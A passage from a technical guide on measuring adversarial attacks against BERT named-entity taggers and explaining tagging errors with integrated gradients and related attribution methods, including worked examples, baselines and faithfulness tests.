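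The report should give success rates at several thresholds, along with the encoder, the scale and whether the comparison was with the original sentence. The tester should rerun the attack at each threshold. BERT-Attack's developers instead generated all their examples first and then removed those with low scores. This can understate the success rate, because a search that applied the threshold might have found another example that met it. Reporting several thresholds also makes it easier to tell a better search from a looser constraint. When Morris and colleagues gave TextFooler and GeneticAttack the same constraints, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, though earlier papers had reported the opposite.

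Finally, people should relabel the names in a random sample of the altered sentences that caused tagging errors, without seeing the original sentences or the tagger's output. The sample should also include some unaltered sentences to show how often people disagree with the dataset's own labels. A separate group can compare each altered sentence with its original and judge whether the meaning is preserved.

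If an attack succeeds on 40% of sentences and 85 of 100 sampled successes have kept their labels, the corrected success rate is 0.40 × 0.85 = 34%. At this sample size, the 85% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 31% to 37%, before allowing for uncertainty in the 40%.

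## Computing which tokens drove a tag

Once people have confirmed that an altered sentence kept its correct labels, the tagger's wrong tag is a real error, and a developer will want to know which words caused it. Attribution methods score each token's contribution to a prediction. Gradient attribution calculates these scores from how changes in the token embeddings affect the model's output. Jin and colleagues used such scores to choose which words to attack, and a developer can also compute them for a sentence the tagger got wrong.

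In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method depends on assumptions that users rarely see. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two explanations can therefore disagree without either containing a mistake.

### Which number to explain

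An attribution method explains one number at a time. For a sentiment classifier, the obvious number to explain is the logit of the predicted class. A tagger produces 171 logits for the Sylvain sentence, and each has its own explanation.

One can explain a tag's probability instead of its logit, but the probability hardly changes when the model is confident. The gradient of a softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Sarpong and Commey use the logit as the number to explain in their survey.

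The choice matters most for errors. In "The Republic of China bought flowers", replacing "bought" with "purchased" made a BERT tagger label "Republic" O instead of B-LOC. A developer could explain any of three numbers:

- the logit of O at "Republic", which shows what supports the wrong tag
- the sum of the correct tags' logits over "Republic", "of" and "China", which shows what supports the name as a whole
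- the logit of O minus the logit of B-LOC at "Republic", which shows why the tagger chose one tag over the other

The sum is useful when the tagger loses a whole name, but it can hide a word that supports the tag of one token and weakens that of another. For a single wrong tag, the difference is usually the best choice. It also has an exact meaning in terms of probabilities:

$$z_{\mathrm{O}} - z_{\mathrm{B\text{-}LOC}} = \ln \frac{p_{\mathrm{O}}}{p_{\mathrm{B\text{-}LOC}}}$$

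Suppose the words outside the name have these scores:

| Word | Score for O | Score for B-LOC | Score for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| purchased | +1.0 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| flowers | +0.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 |

Someone who explains only the O logit would blame "The", which raises both logits equally and so doesn't affect the choice between them. Explaining the difference between the two logits identifies "purchased" instead.

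Yin and Neubig (2022) developed this approach for models that predict the next word, in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. For "Can you stop the dog from barking", ordinary methods usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction. The contrastive scores pointed to "dog" when explaining why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and to "stop" when the alternative was "walking".

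Yin and Neubig then tested the method on 12 sets of sentence pairs in which a grammatical rule determines which earlier word should matter. With the language models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive scores generally matched the expected word better than the ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. They argue that ordinary explanations fail because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. A tagger chooses among only a handful of tags, so the contrastive method may help less there.

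### Plain gradients and gradient times input

Let $F$ be the chosen number and $e_i$ the embedding of token $i$. There are two simple ways to turn the gradient $\nabla_{e_i} F$ into a score:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} F \rVert \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} F$$

The first is the gradient length that CWBA uses to rank words. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a token raises or lowers $F$. The second is gradient times input, which can be positive or negative. It estimates how much $F$ would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming $F$ changes at a constant rate along the way.

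That assumption often fails. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero, although changing $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a sentence contains several strong clues that a word is a location, a small change to any one of them may have little effect on the tagger's output.

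### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this problem by collecting gradients along a path. Integrated gradients (IG) starts from a baseline $x'$, a neutral input, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$. The score of dimension $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

For the flat function, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

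The function $F = x_1 x_2$ shows how the method divides credit between two inputs. Take the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, the point is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $3\alpha$ there, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2 \int_0^1 3\alpha \, d\alpha = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3 \int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 3$$

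| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Only the last row adds up to $F(2,3) - F(0,0) = 6$. Gradient times input attributes the whole product to each input, so it counts the product twice.

#### Completeness

The scores of integrated gradients always add up to the change in $F$ between the baseline and the input, a property called completeness:

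$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful. If $F$ is a logit and a word scores 2, the method attributes two points of the logit's rise to that word.

Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each a score of 0.5. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and they call the choice between the methods somewhat subjective. The same choice arises when a tag depends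 on both a name and a context word.

Integrated gradients is also linear. If the baseline stays the same, the scores for the difference between two logits equal the scores for the first minus the scores for the second. A developer can therefore compute the scores for the O and B-LOC logits separately and look at both before subtracting. Gradient lengths can't be subtracted this way.

#### Choosing the number of steps

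A program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the product of 2 and 3, this gives each input a score of $3(1 + 1/m)$. With $m = 20$ steps, the scores are 3.15 each and add up to 6.3 instead of 6, an error of 5%.

Completeness makes it possible to measure this error on a real model, where nobody knows the exact integral. The error is

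$$\Delta = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the true difference, and they recommend adding steps if it is further off. A translation system needed 100 to 1,000 steps. Percentage errors can mislead when the developer is explaining the difference between two tags, because $F(x) - F(x')$ may be close to zero. An error of 0.05 is negligible if the difference is 5 but not if it is 0.1, so the developer should also check the absolute error.

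The check also catches programming mistakes. A short implementation in a course notebook by Potts computes each point as $(x' + k/m)(x - x')$. This is correct only for a baseline of zero, so anyone who reuses it with a mask token as the baseline should find that the scores no longer add up.

A small error doesn't mean that the explanation is good, since completeness holds for any baseline, however poor. Using more steps reduces the error but may not improve the explanation. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, increased the number of steps from 50 to 250 on a BERT sentiment classifier, and the error fell from 0.304 to 0.055. Removing the top-scoring words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.345 when the scores came from 50 steps and by 0.352 when they came from 250, so the ranking had hardly improved.

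### Settings for BERT

#### The baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no information and gives a model score near zero. For text they use the zero vector, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial for the attribution library Captum, uses the padding token that fills out short texts and calls it one of the most common choices.

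Enguehard prefers the mask token, which stood in for many different words during BERT's pre-training. The padding token's embedding has no such training and could lie close to a real word's. But most words in BERT's pre-training sentences were visible, so a sentence made entirely of masks is still unusual input. Enguehard treats the padding embedding as a vector of zeros. This may not be true of a particular model, but it is easy to check.

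A baseline is unlikely to be neutral between a tagger's labels. Most words in the tagger's training data are O, so it may well favour O when the input is all masks. Suppose the O logit is 4 points above the B-LOC logit for the baseline and 1 point above it for the altered sentence. The tagger outputs O, but the word scores for O minus B-LOC add up to −3. Together, the words favoured the correct tag, but too weakly to overcome O's 4-point lead at the baseline. Someone who saw only the word scores might conclude that the sentence as a whole favoured O, so an explanation should always include $F(x')$.

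#### Positions and special tokens

The baseline should keep BERT's position embeddings, because the question is what the word contributed, not what its place in the sentence contributed. There are two ways to do this:

- The path can change only the token embeddings, and the model adds the same positions at every point. A zero vector then doesn't reach the first layer as zero, because the position and segment embeddings remain and BERT rescales them.
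- The path can run between the outputs of the whole embedding layer, one for the real sentence and one for a sentence of masks or padding. Both already include the positions. A vector of zeros at this point would remove them.

The two versions give different scores, so the developer should state which one they used.

The markers at the start and end of the sentence should be the same in the baseline as in the input. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a translation system, they set the embeddings of all tokens except these markers to zero. If the path changes only token embeddings, a marker that stays the same has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so its score is zero. If the baseline replaces the markers, some of the credit goes to tokens that nobody can edit.

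#### From dimensions to words

Integrated gradients gives each embedding dimension a score, so each token in BERT-base has 768 scores. Adding them gives the token's score, and adding the scores of a word's pieces gives the word's score. Both steps preserve completeness, but averaging over the pieces does not. Adding also makes it possible to compare a word with its misspelling, such as "boston" with "bosfon", which is split into three pieces.

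Signed scores can cancel out when summed. If the four pieces of "Sylvain" score +0.9, −0.7, +0.1 and +0.2, the word scores +0.5. Summing absolute values instead gives 1.9, which may rank the word much higher. The signed total shows whether the word as a whole supported the tag. The absolute total captures the strong opposing effects of its pieces but, like summed gradient lengths, tends to favour words with many pieces. Signed scores are generally better for finding the cause of an error, and the developer can check the individual pieces if a word's total is suspiciously small.

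### Paths that stay near real words

A point halfway between the embeddings of "Brooklyn" and the mask token is usually not the embedding of any token. BERT never received such vectors in training, so its gradients there may reveal little about how it handles real text.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a path that passes close to real words. The method starts at the original word and moves through neighbouring words in the vocabulary until it reaches the baseline. Each coordinate of a new point must lie between the corresponding coordinates of the current word and the baseline, so the method adjusts any of a neighbour's coordinates that fall outside this range.

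Suppose the word is at (4, 4), the baseline is at (0, 0) and the path has four steps. A neighbour at (3, 5) has a valid first coordinate, but its second is too high. The method replaces the second coordinate with 3, which is a quarter of the way from 4 to 0, giving the point (3, 3). One version of the method picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and another picks the one with the most valid coordinates.

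On a BERT sentiment classifier, the second version reduced the average distance to the nearest real word from 0.302 to 0.173. Sanyal and Ren report better explanations than integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The search for neighbours may account for little of the gain, because on IMDB film reviews, choosing words at random from the whole vocabulary achieved about 90% of the improvement on their main measure.

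Adding steps doesn't reduce the completeness error here, because it also lengthens the path. Sanyal and Ren instead insert extra points halfway between existing ones. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) changes the order of the search by first placing evenly spaced points on the straight line and then looking for the word nearest to each.

### One word at a time

Enguehard argues that integrated gradients moves all the words towards the baseline together, so the sentences along the path may mean something quite different from the original. Sequential integrated gradients (SIG) instead moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

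The table compares the methods on BERT sentiment classifiers, using results from Enguehard's paper. Each figure is the average drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the 20% of words with the highest scores, so higher is better. Rotten Tomatoes, like SST-2, contains sentences from film reviews.

| Method | SST-2, padding | SST-2, mask | IMDB, padding | IMDB, mask | Rotten Tomatoes, padding | Rotten Tomatoes, mask |
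|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.307 |
| Discretized | 0.292 | 0.287 | 0.192 | 0.207 | 0.267 | 0.293 |
| Sequential | 0.393 | 0.392 | 0.352 | 0.364 | 0.360 | 0.390 |

Integrated gradients improves a lot when its baseline uses the mask token instead of padding. The discretized version is better than ordinary integrated gradients with padding but worse with masks, so Sanyal and Ren's gain may come more from a weak baseline than from the shape of the path. The sequential version does best in every column, although ordinary integrated gradients was slightly ahead for two combinations of other models and datasets.

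Enguehard also reports log-odds, which measure the effect of replacing the top words instead of removing them. The log-odds can't be compared between the two baselines, because the test itself probably used a different replacement token for each. Gradient times input doesn't use a baseline, yet its log-odds on SST-2 changed from −0.454 to −0.263, while its scores in the table hardly change.

The sequential method has a simpler equivalent. Let $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ be the sentence with token $i$ masked. Enguehard shows that the scores of a token's dimensions add up to

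$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

The right-hand side is the change in $F$ when a mask replaces the token. Running the model on both sentences gives this change directly, without gradients. Enguehard then divides all the scores by a common factor, which doesn't change their order. Masking each of the 17 ordinary tokens of the Sylvain sentence in turn takes 18 forward passes. Sequential integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 850 forward and backward passes to approximate the same 17 numbers. Enguehard needed about five days to explain 2,000 IMDB reviews and did not compare the method with plain masking.

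This also helps explain the good results in the table. The test removes the top-scoring words, and the sequential method has already measured something close to the effect of removing each one.

Masking scores, unlike those from integrated gradients, don't always add up to the total change in the output. For $F = x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), setting either input to zero lowers $F$ by 6, so each input scores 6 and the total is 12, although $F$ is only 6. Each masking score measures the effect of removing one word, not that word's share of the result. When several words contain the same clue, masking any one of them may have no effect, so all of them can score near zero. For short sentences, a developer can easily compute both kinds of score and look more closely where they disagree.

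### Running integrated gradients on a tagger

Captum, an open-source library for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, includes integrated gradients and many other methods. Its two BERT tutorials cover question answering, not tagging. The second, *Bert SQUAD Interpret2*, uses version 4.3.0 of Hugging Face's transformers library, so its code may need changes. Captum now requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later, according to its *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*. TextAttack's documentation has a shorter example that applies Captum to a BERT classifier's embedding layer.

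The main change for a tagger is that the code has to select a token as well as a label. The steps are:

1. Put the model in evaluation mode, which switches off the random dropout used in training. Tokenize the sentence and keep the record of which pieces belong to which word.
2. Run the tagger and find the token with the wrong tag. Count the start marker when noting its position, or the explanation will be for the token next to it.
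3. Write a forward function that takes token numbers and an attention mask and returns a single value per sentence, such as the O logit minus the B-LOC logit at that position. For a whole name, add up the values at the pieces whose tags the tagger actually uses. To explain a single logit, one can instead give Captum the token position and the label number as its target.
4. Create a `LayerIntegratedGradients` object from this function and the embedding layer. Choosing BERT's whole embedding layer, as TextAttack's example does, includes the positions. Choosing only the token embeddings leaves them fixed.
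5. Build the baseline by copying the token numbers and replacing all of them except the start and end markers with the mask token. Captum's helper `TokenReferenceBase` repeats one reference token for the whole length, so the markers have to be put back afterwards.
6. Compute the scores with 50 steps and ask Captum to return the completeness error. Increase the number of steps if the error is large.
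7. Add up the dimensions of each token and the pieces of each word, keeping the signs. Record $F(x)$ and $F(x')$ next to the scores.

The attention mask marks which tokens BERT should ignore as padding. The baseline must use the same mask as the real sentence. Some programs create the mask automatically by marking every padding token to be ignored, which would hide the whole sentence if the baseline is made of padding tokens.

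If the tagger has a CRF layer, the logit at one token doesn't determine that token's tag. The developer can instead explain the difference in total score between the complete tag sequence the tagger chose and the correct one.

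## Explaining an error and testing the explanation

To see what the attack changed, the developer needs attribution scores for both the original and the altered sentence. A word that favours the wrong tag in the altered sentence may favour it just as strongly in the original, where the tagger made no mistake.

### Comparing the clean and attacked sentences

The number to explain is the margin of the wrong tag over the right one:

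$$D = z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{right}}$$

The wrong tag is the one that the tagger chose after the attack, and the developer uses the same two tags for both sentences. $D$ is negative while the tagger prefers the right tag and positive once it prefers the wrong one, so a word with a positive score pushes towards the error. The comparison has four steps:

1. Confirm that the original label is still correct.
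2. Compute integrated gradients for $D$ in each sentence, using masks between the start and end markers as the baseline.
3. Add up the scores of each word's pieces and align the words. An altered word shares a row with the word it replaced, and an inserted word gets a row of its own.
4. Subtract each clean score from the attacked one.

The first step can end the investigation. *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance* used attribution to examine two apparent errors of a BERT classifier, and in both cases the dataset's label was wrong. One record misspelled "flualprazolam", a benzodiazepine. The tokenizer split the name into pieces, but the classifier still detected the drug class that the labeller had missed.

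Let $x$ be the clean sentence, $\tilde{x}$ the attacked one, $b$ and $\tilde{b}$ their baselines, and $s_w$ and $\tilde{s}_w$ the scores of word $w$. Because integrated gradients add up to the difference from the baseline,

$$D(\tilde{x}) - D(x) = \sum_w (\tilde{s}_w - s_w) + D(\tilde{b}) - D(b)$$

If both sentences have the same number of tokens, their baselines are identical and the last two terms cancel. A typo that adds subwords makes the second baseline longer, so the developer has to record both baseline margins.

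#### A typo in a name

In this example, a tagger that lowercases all text receives the sentence "flights from boston to denver" with "boston" mistyped as "bosfon". It splits the mistyped name into bo, ##sf and ##on, and labels the first piece O instead of B-LOC. The numbers in this table and the next are invented for illustration.

| | Clean | Attacked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +2.0 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
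| flights | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| from | −1.5 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| boston / bosfon | −5.0 | +1.1 | +6.1 |
| to | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| denver | −0.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Margin $D$ | −6.0 | +0.4 | +6.4 |

Almost all of the change comes from the name, while the word "from" supports a location slightly more than before. This suggests that the tagger no longer recognizes Boston and that the context is too weak to make up for it.

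The pieces may have pushed the tagger towards O as well as removing evidence of the name. Suppose bo scores +0.3, ##sf +1.0 and ##on −0.2, so that the middle piece pushes hardest towards O. The developer can check this by replacing all three pieces with masks. If $D$ stays near +0.4, the typo did about as much harm as hiding the name, but if $D$ falls to −1.5, the typo did more. The Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* warns that such differences between pieces make word scores hard to interpret.

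#### A synonym in the context

In "The Republic of China bought flowers", replacing "bought" with "purchased" made the tagger label "Republic" as O instead of B-LOC. If each verb is a single token, the two baselines are the same.

| | Clean | Attacked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| The | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Republic | −2.1 | −1.6 | +0.5 |
| of | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
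| China | −1.4 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| bought / purchased | −0.8 | +2.5 | +3.3 |
| flowers | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Margin $D$ | −3.4 | +0.9 | +4.3 |

The verb accounts for 3.3 of the 4.3 points, which suggests that the tag of "Republic" depends on the neighbouring verb. In this invented case, most of the damage comes from the tagger's response to "purchased". The tagger relied little on "bought", which contributed only 0.8 points of support. Losing those points alone would have left the margin at −2.6 and the tag correct.

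The tagger also changed the tag of "China" from I-LOC to B-LOC, so it still found a location but put its beginning in the wrong place. The margin at "Republic" cannot reveal this error, but the developer can check two more margins at "China", one between location and O and the other between B-LOC and I-LOC. If the first barely changes and the second changes sign, the tagger has misplaced the boundary but kept the location type. Word scores for the second margin can then suggest whether the new verb or the other words of the name contributed more to the shift.

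### The clean sentence as baseline

The path can also start at the clean sentence instead of a row of masks. Up to numerical error, the scores then add up to $D(\tilde{x}) - D(x)$, which is the change that needs explaining. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) uses a related path from an adversarial example to the original input, and argues that this removes the arbitrary choice of a baseline. Reversing a straight path only reverses the signs of the scores.

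When only one word is replaced by a synonym, this method adds no information beyond the margins. Every unchanged token has the same embedding at both ends of the path, so its score is always zero, and "purchased" would receive all 4.3 points however the tagger had processed it. "China" would score zero even though its support fell by half a point in the table, so a zero would not mean that the word had no effect on the tagger.

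The method is more useful when an attack has changed several words, because it divides the change in the margin among them. But the points along the path are still not real text, which is Sanyal and Ren's objection to ordinary integrated gradients.

The method often cannot be used on typos because they change the number of pieces in a word. "Boston" has one embedding and "bosfon" has three, so the two sentences do not line up. The developer could add two masks after "boston", but the path would then start from a different sentence, with the later words shifted two places, and its margin might not equal that of the clean sentence. For these typos, two separate explanations with mask baselines are easier to interpret.

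### Studies of tagger errors

Nobody seems to have published a study that uses gradient attribution to explain a tagger's errors on adversarial text. Jin and colleagues combine integrated gradients with attacks on taggers, but they use the attribution scores to choose which words to replace.

*Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (2020) examines taggers without using gradients. It adds gates to a model to measure how much weight the model gives to a word and to its context. Context had some influence, but taggers mostly succeeded by recognizing particular words as names of a certain type. A BERT tagger did not always use context better than older recurrent taggers. Given only the context, an older tagger and a BERT tagger were right on very different examples, so an explanation of one tagger's errors may not apply to another.

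The closest gradient-based work is on classifiers. *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models* applied integrated gradients to models that assign brain-imaging protocols, but its test of the resulting scores measured overall F1 and did not explain individual errors.

*Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach* examined 44 confident mistakes by ClinicalBERT, a medical version of BERT, trained here to detect left-right confusions in radiology reports. Of the 220 top-ranked words, five per mistake, only 103 (47%) were relevant to the task. The study concludes that the model often relies on unrelated features. This conclusion would be more convincing alongside the same figure for correct predictions, since a short report may not contain five relevant words.

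Attribution may also work less well on errors than on correct predictions. According to *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024), most evaluations use only correctly classified texts, because attribution methods usually perform poorly on misclassified ones. The study also included an experiment on 100 misclassified texts per dataset, with 400 crowd workers. When the workers saw the top five words from integrated gradients, their accuracy on AG News was 50%, significantly better than with the other methods. Guessing among the dataset's four topics would give 25%.

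#### Does the tagger rely too much on "matches"?

In their earlier manuscript, Jin and colleagues interpret one tagging error. Replacing "matches" with "games" in "Ronaldo will play nine matches against Manchester United" changed the tag of "Ronaldo" from person to organization. They take this as a sign of "over-reliance on the word 'matches'", but their other versions of the sentence make this interpretation doubtful.

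| Change | Tag of the player's name |
|---|---|
| None | person |
| "ten" for "nine" | person |
| "games" for "matches" | organization |
| "for" for "against" | organization |
| "Messi" for "Ronaldo" | organization |

If these are real outputs, the tagger also failed twice with "matches" still in place. The same reasoning would imply that it relies too much on "against" as well. A simpler explanation is that the tagger scored "person" only slightly above another label in the original sentence, so many small edits could change the label.

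The swap also does two things at once, because it removes one word and adds another:

$$D_{\text{games}} - D_{\text{matches}} = (D_{\text{mask}} - D_{\text{matches}}) + (D_{\text{games}} - D_{\text{mask}})$$

If the margin were −1.0 with "matches", −0.7 with a mask in its place and +0.5 with "games", losing "matches" would account for only 0.3 of the 1.5-point change. The tagger's response to "games" would account for the other 1.2. Jin and colleagues report no such test for this sentence.

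To test their explanation, one could mask "matches", replace it with other nouns such as "contests" and "tournaments", and repeat the changes in sentences about other players. The tagger relies on "matches" if the margin moves towards the error whenever the word disappears, and moves further than when other words disappear. A good tagger should use context, so showing *over*-reliance would also require sentences in which "matches" suggests the wrong label and the tagger predicts that label. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* found the opposite fault, too little reliance on context, in every tagger it tested, although the fine-tuned BERT models did much better than older ones.

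### Testing an explanation

The Alan Turing Institute notes that integrated gradients cannot establish which words caused a prediction. To find out, the developer has to change the high-scoring words and measure the effect on the margin.

Two common measures are comprehensiveness, the effect of removing the most important words, and sufficiency, the effect of keeping only those words. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) calculates both from the model's confidence and averages them over increasing numbers of words. Adapted to a tagger's margin, they are

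$$C_k = D(\tilde{x}) - D(\tilde{x} \text{ without the top } k \text{ words})$$

$$S_k = D(\tilde{x}) - D(\text{only the top } k \text{ words of } \tilde{x})$$

If the top-ranked words cause the error, $C_k$ should be large and $S_k$ close to zero. The ranking should put the words with the highest positive scores first, because words with negative scores make the error less likely. The tagger gives no tag to a deleted word, so the developer can leave the mistagged token in place throughout or mask it in a separate test.

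These measures come from work on classifiers. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes softer versions that randomly mask parts of each token's embedding according to its score, instead of removing whole words. It tests them only on classification and leaves sequence labelling, which includes NER, to future work.

#### Random words as a control

Removing any word may disturb the tagger, so the result should be compared with a baseline. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses randomly chosen tokens for this, as many as the explanations select on average.

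The developers of the brain-imaging classifiers instead compared removing the words with the highest importance scores, which lowered F1 from 0.89 to 0.62, with removing those with the lowest, which lowered it only to 0.86. They regard this as strong evidence that the scores are valid. The result does show that the scores contain information, but removing random words would be a fairer comparison, because the lowest-scoring words may be mostly function words.

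Success on a single sentence is weak evidence for an explanation. "The Republic of China purchased flowers" has only three words outside the name, so a random ranking would put the most influential one first a third of the time. Across 100 sentences with ten candidate words each, a random ranking would succeed about 10 times. If the explanation succeeds 40 times, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

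The control words should also be about as common as the words they are compared with. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found that changes to rare words shift a model's embeddings more. A rare synonym might therefore have a large effect simply because it is rare.

#### Deleting, masking and restoring

The result can depend on how a word is removed. *ICE* (2026) recommends using at least two removal methods, comparing each with removing random words, and treating any disagreement between the methods as uncertainty about the explanation. For example, a tester could mask the word in one test and replace it with a plausible alternative in another. *ICE* also reports strong results for integrated gradients on encoder models, the family that includes BERT.

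*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an explanation is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of changes to the input within a stated tolerance and the model was trained on inputs changed in the same way. Ordinary deletion tests fail the second condition. Masking is a borderline case for taggers, because BERT's pre-training inputs contain many masks but its fine-tuning inputs for NER usually contain none.

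Adversarial pairs offer a more natural test, since the original words are known. If an attack changed three words, the developer can restore each one separately and see how far the margin moves back. Suppose $D$ is +1.2 after the attack, restoring one word lowers it to −2.0, and restoring either of the others lowers it only to +0.9. The edit to the first of these words then contributed most to the error, and a good explanation should give that word the largest change in score. The developer should also restore pairs of words, because two edits may raise $D$ only in combination. If the attack changed a single word, restoring it recreates the clean sentence, so trying several other synonyms is more informative.

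#### Other baselines and other training runs

The developer should repeat the explanation with a different baseline, such as padding instead of masks. If "purchased" ranks first with one baseline and "China" with the other, the developer has to use the deletion and restoration tests to choose between the two explanations.

Random seeds can affect both the explanation method and the tagger. Methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP sample altered inputs at random, so *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* averages their scores over three seeds. Integrated gradients does not sample at random and gives practically the same scores each time for the same tagger and settings. But retraining the tagger with another seed produces a different model, which may rely on different words.

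*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, five times on SST-2 and found that the order of importance was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs. In a simulation that added random noise to the model's attention weights, 88% of 59 pairs changed order in more than a tenth of the variants. The lower figure from fine-tuning suggests that the simulation exaggerated the problem. These results concern importance scores based on attention, not gradients, and the paper calls them preliminary.

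Explanations that differ between training runs may both be correct, because the models themselves may differ. Someone repairing one deployed tagger needs to explain only that tagger, but a general claim, such as that BERT taggers depend on verbs, needs evidence from several training runs.

### When the attack chose its words by gradient

CWBA, the white-box character attack, edits only the one or two words with the longest gradients. Integrated gradients will probably give many of the same words high scores, because both methods measure how strongly the tagger's logits respond to an embedding. It would then be circular to conclude that the tagger failed on its most important words, because the attack never edits the others, which might have worked just as well.

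Deletion tests are also uninformative for attacks that rank words by deletion. Dirkson and colleagues' attack picks words whose removal lowers the model's score for the correct label, so finding the same effect in a later deletion test confirms nothing new.

Choosing at random which words to alter removes only part of the circularity. An attack keeps only the edits that changed a tag, so in a collection of successful single-word attacks, altering each word changed a tag in its sentence. An explanation may rank these words highly only because they are unusual.

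A better design changes every word in turn, or a random sample of words, and records the edits that fail to cause an error as well as those that succeed. The developer computes the attribution scores on the clean sentences before making any edits. The scores are useful if successful edits fall on highly scored words more often than failed edits do. Every word should have the same number and kind of substitutes, because a word with 50 substitutes has more chances to cause an error than a word with two.

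Jin and colleagues avoid this circularity by using random word choice as a control. Their comparison is evidence that the corrected ranking helps an attacker choose words, but it doesn't show that the scores explain any particular error.

### How much explanations change when the prediction does not

Comparing the attribution scores of a clean and an attacked sentence assumes that the scores would have stayed much the same if the tagger had not made the error. Two studies from 2022 cast doubt on this. In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues altered sentences from SST-2 so that a RoBERTa classifier kept its prediction but the integrated gradients changed as much as possible. They counted an attack as successful if the cosine similarity between the old and new scores fell below a threshold.

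| Edit | Success | Average words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 86.0% | 1.8 |
| Synonym | 67.1% | 1.6 |
| Different inflection | 39.5% | 2.0 |
| Deletion | 32.1% | 3.0 |

The ranking of the edits partly reflects the design, because the misspelling attack targeted the word with the highest score, while the deletion attack removed the words with the lowest. Atmakuri and colleagues also describe averaging the scores of a word's pieces. If they did this for misspellings, a word's score would drop from 1.2 to 0.4 when a typo split it into three pieces, even if the pieces' scores still added up to 1.2.

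Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, measured the change in an explanation relative to the change in the text:

$$k = \max_{\tilde{s}} \frac{\text{distance between explanations}}{\text{distance between texts}}$$

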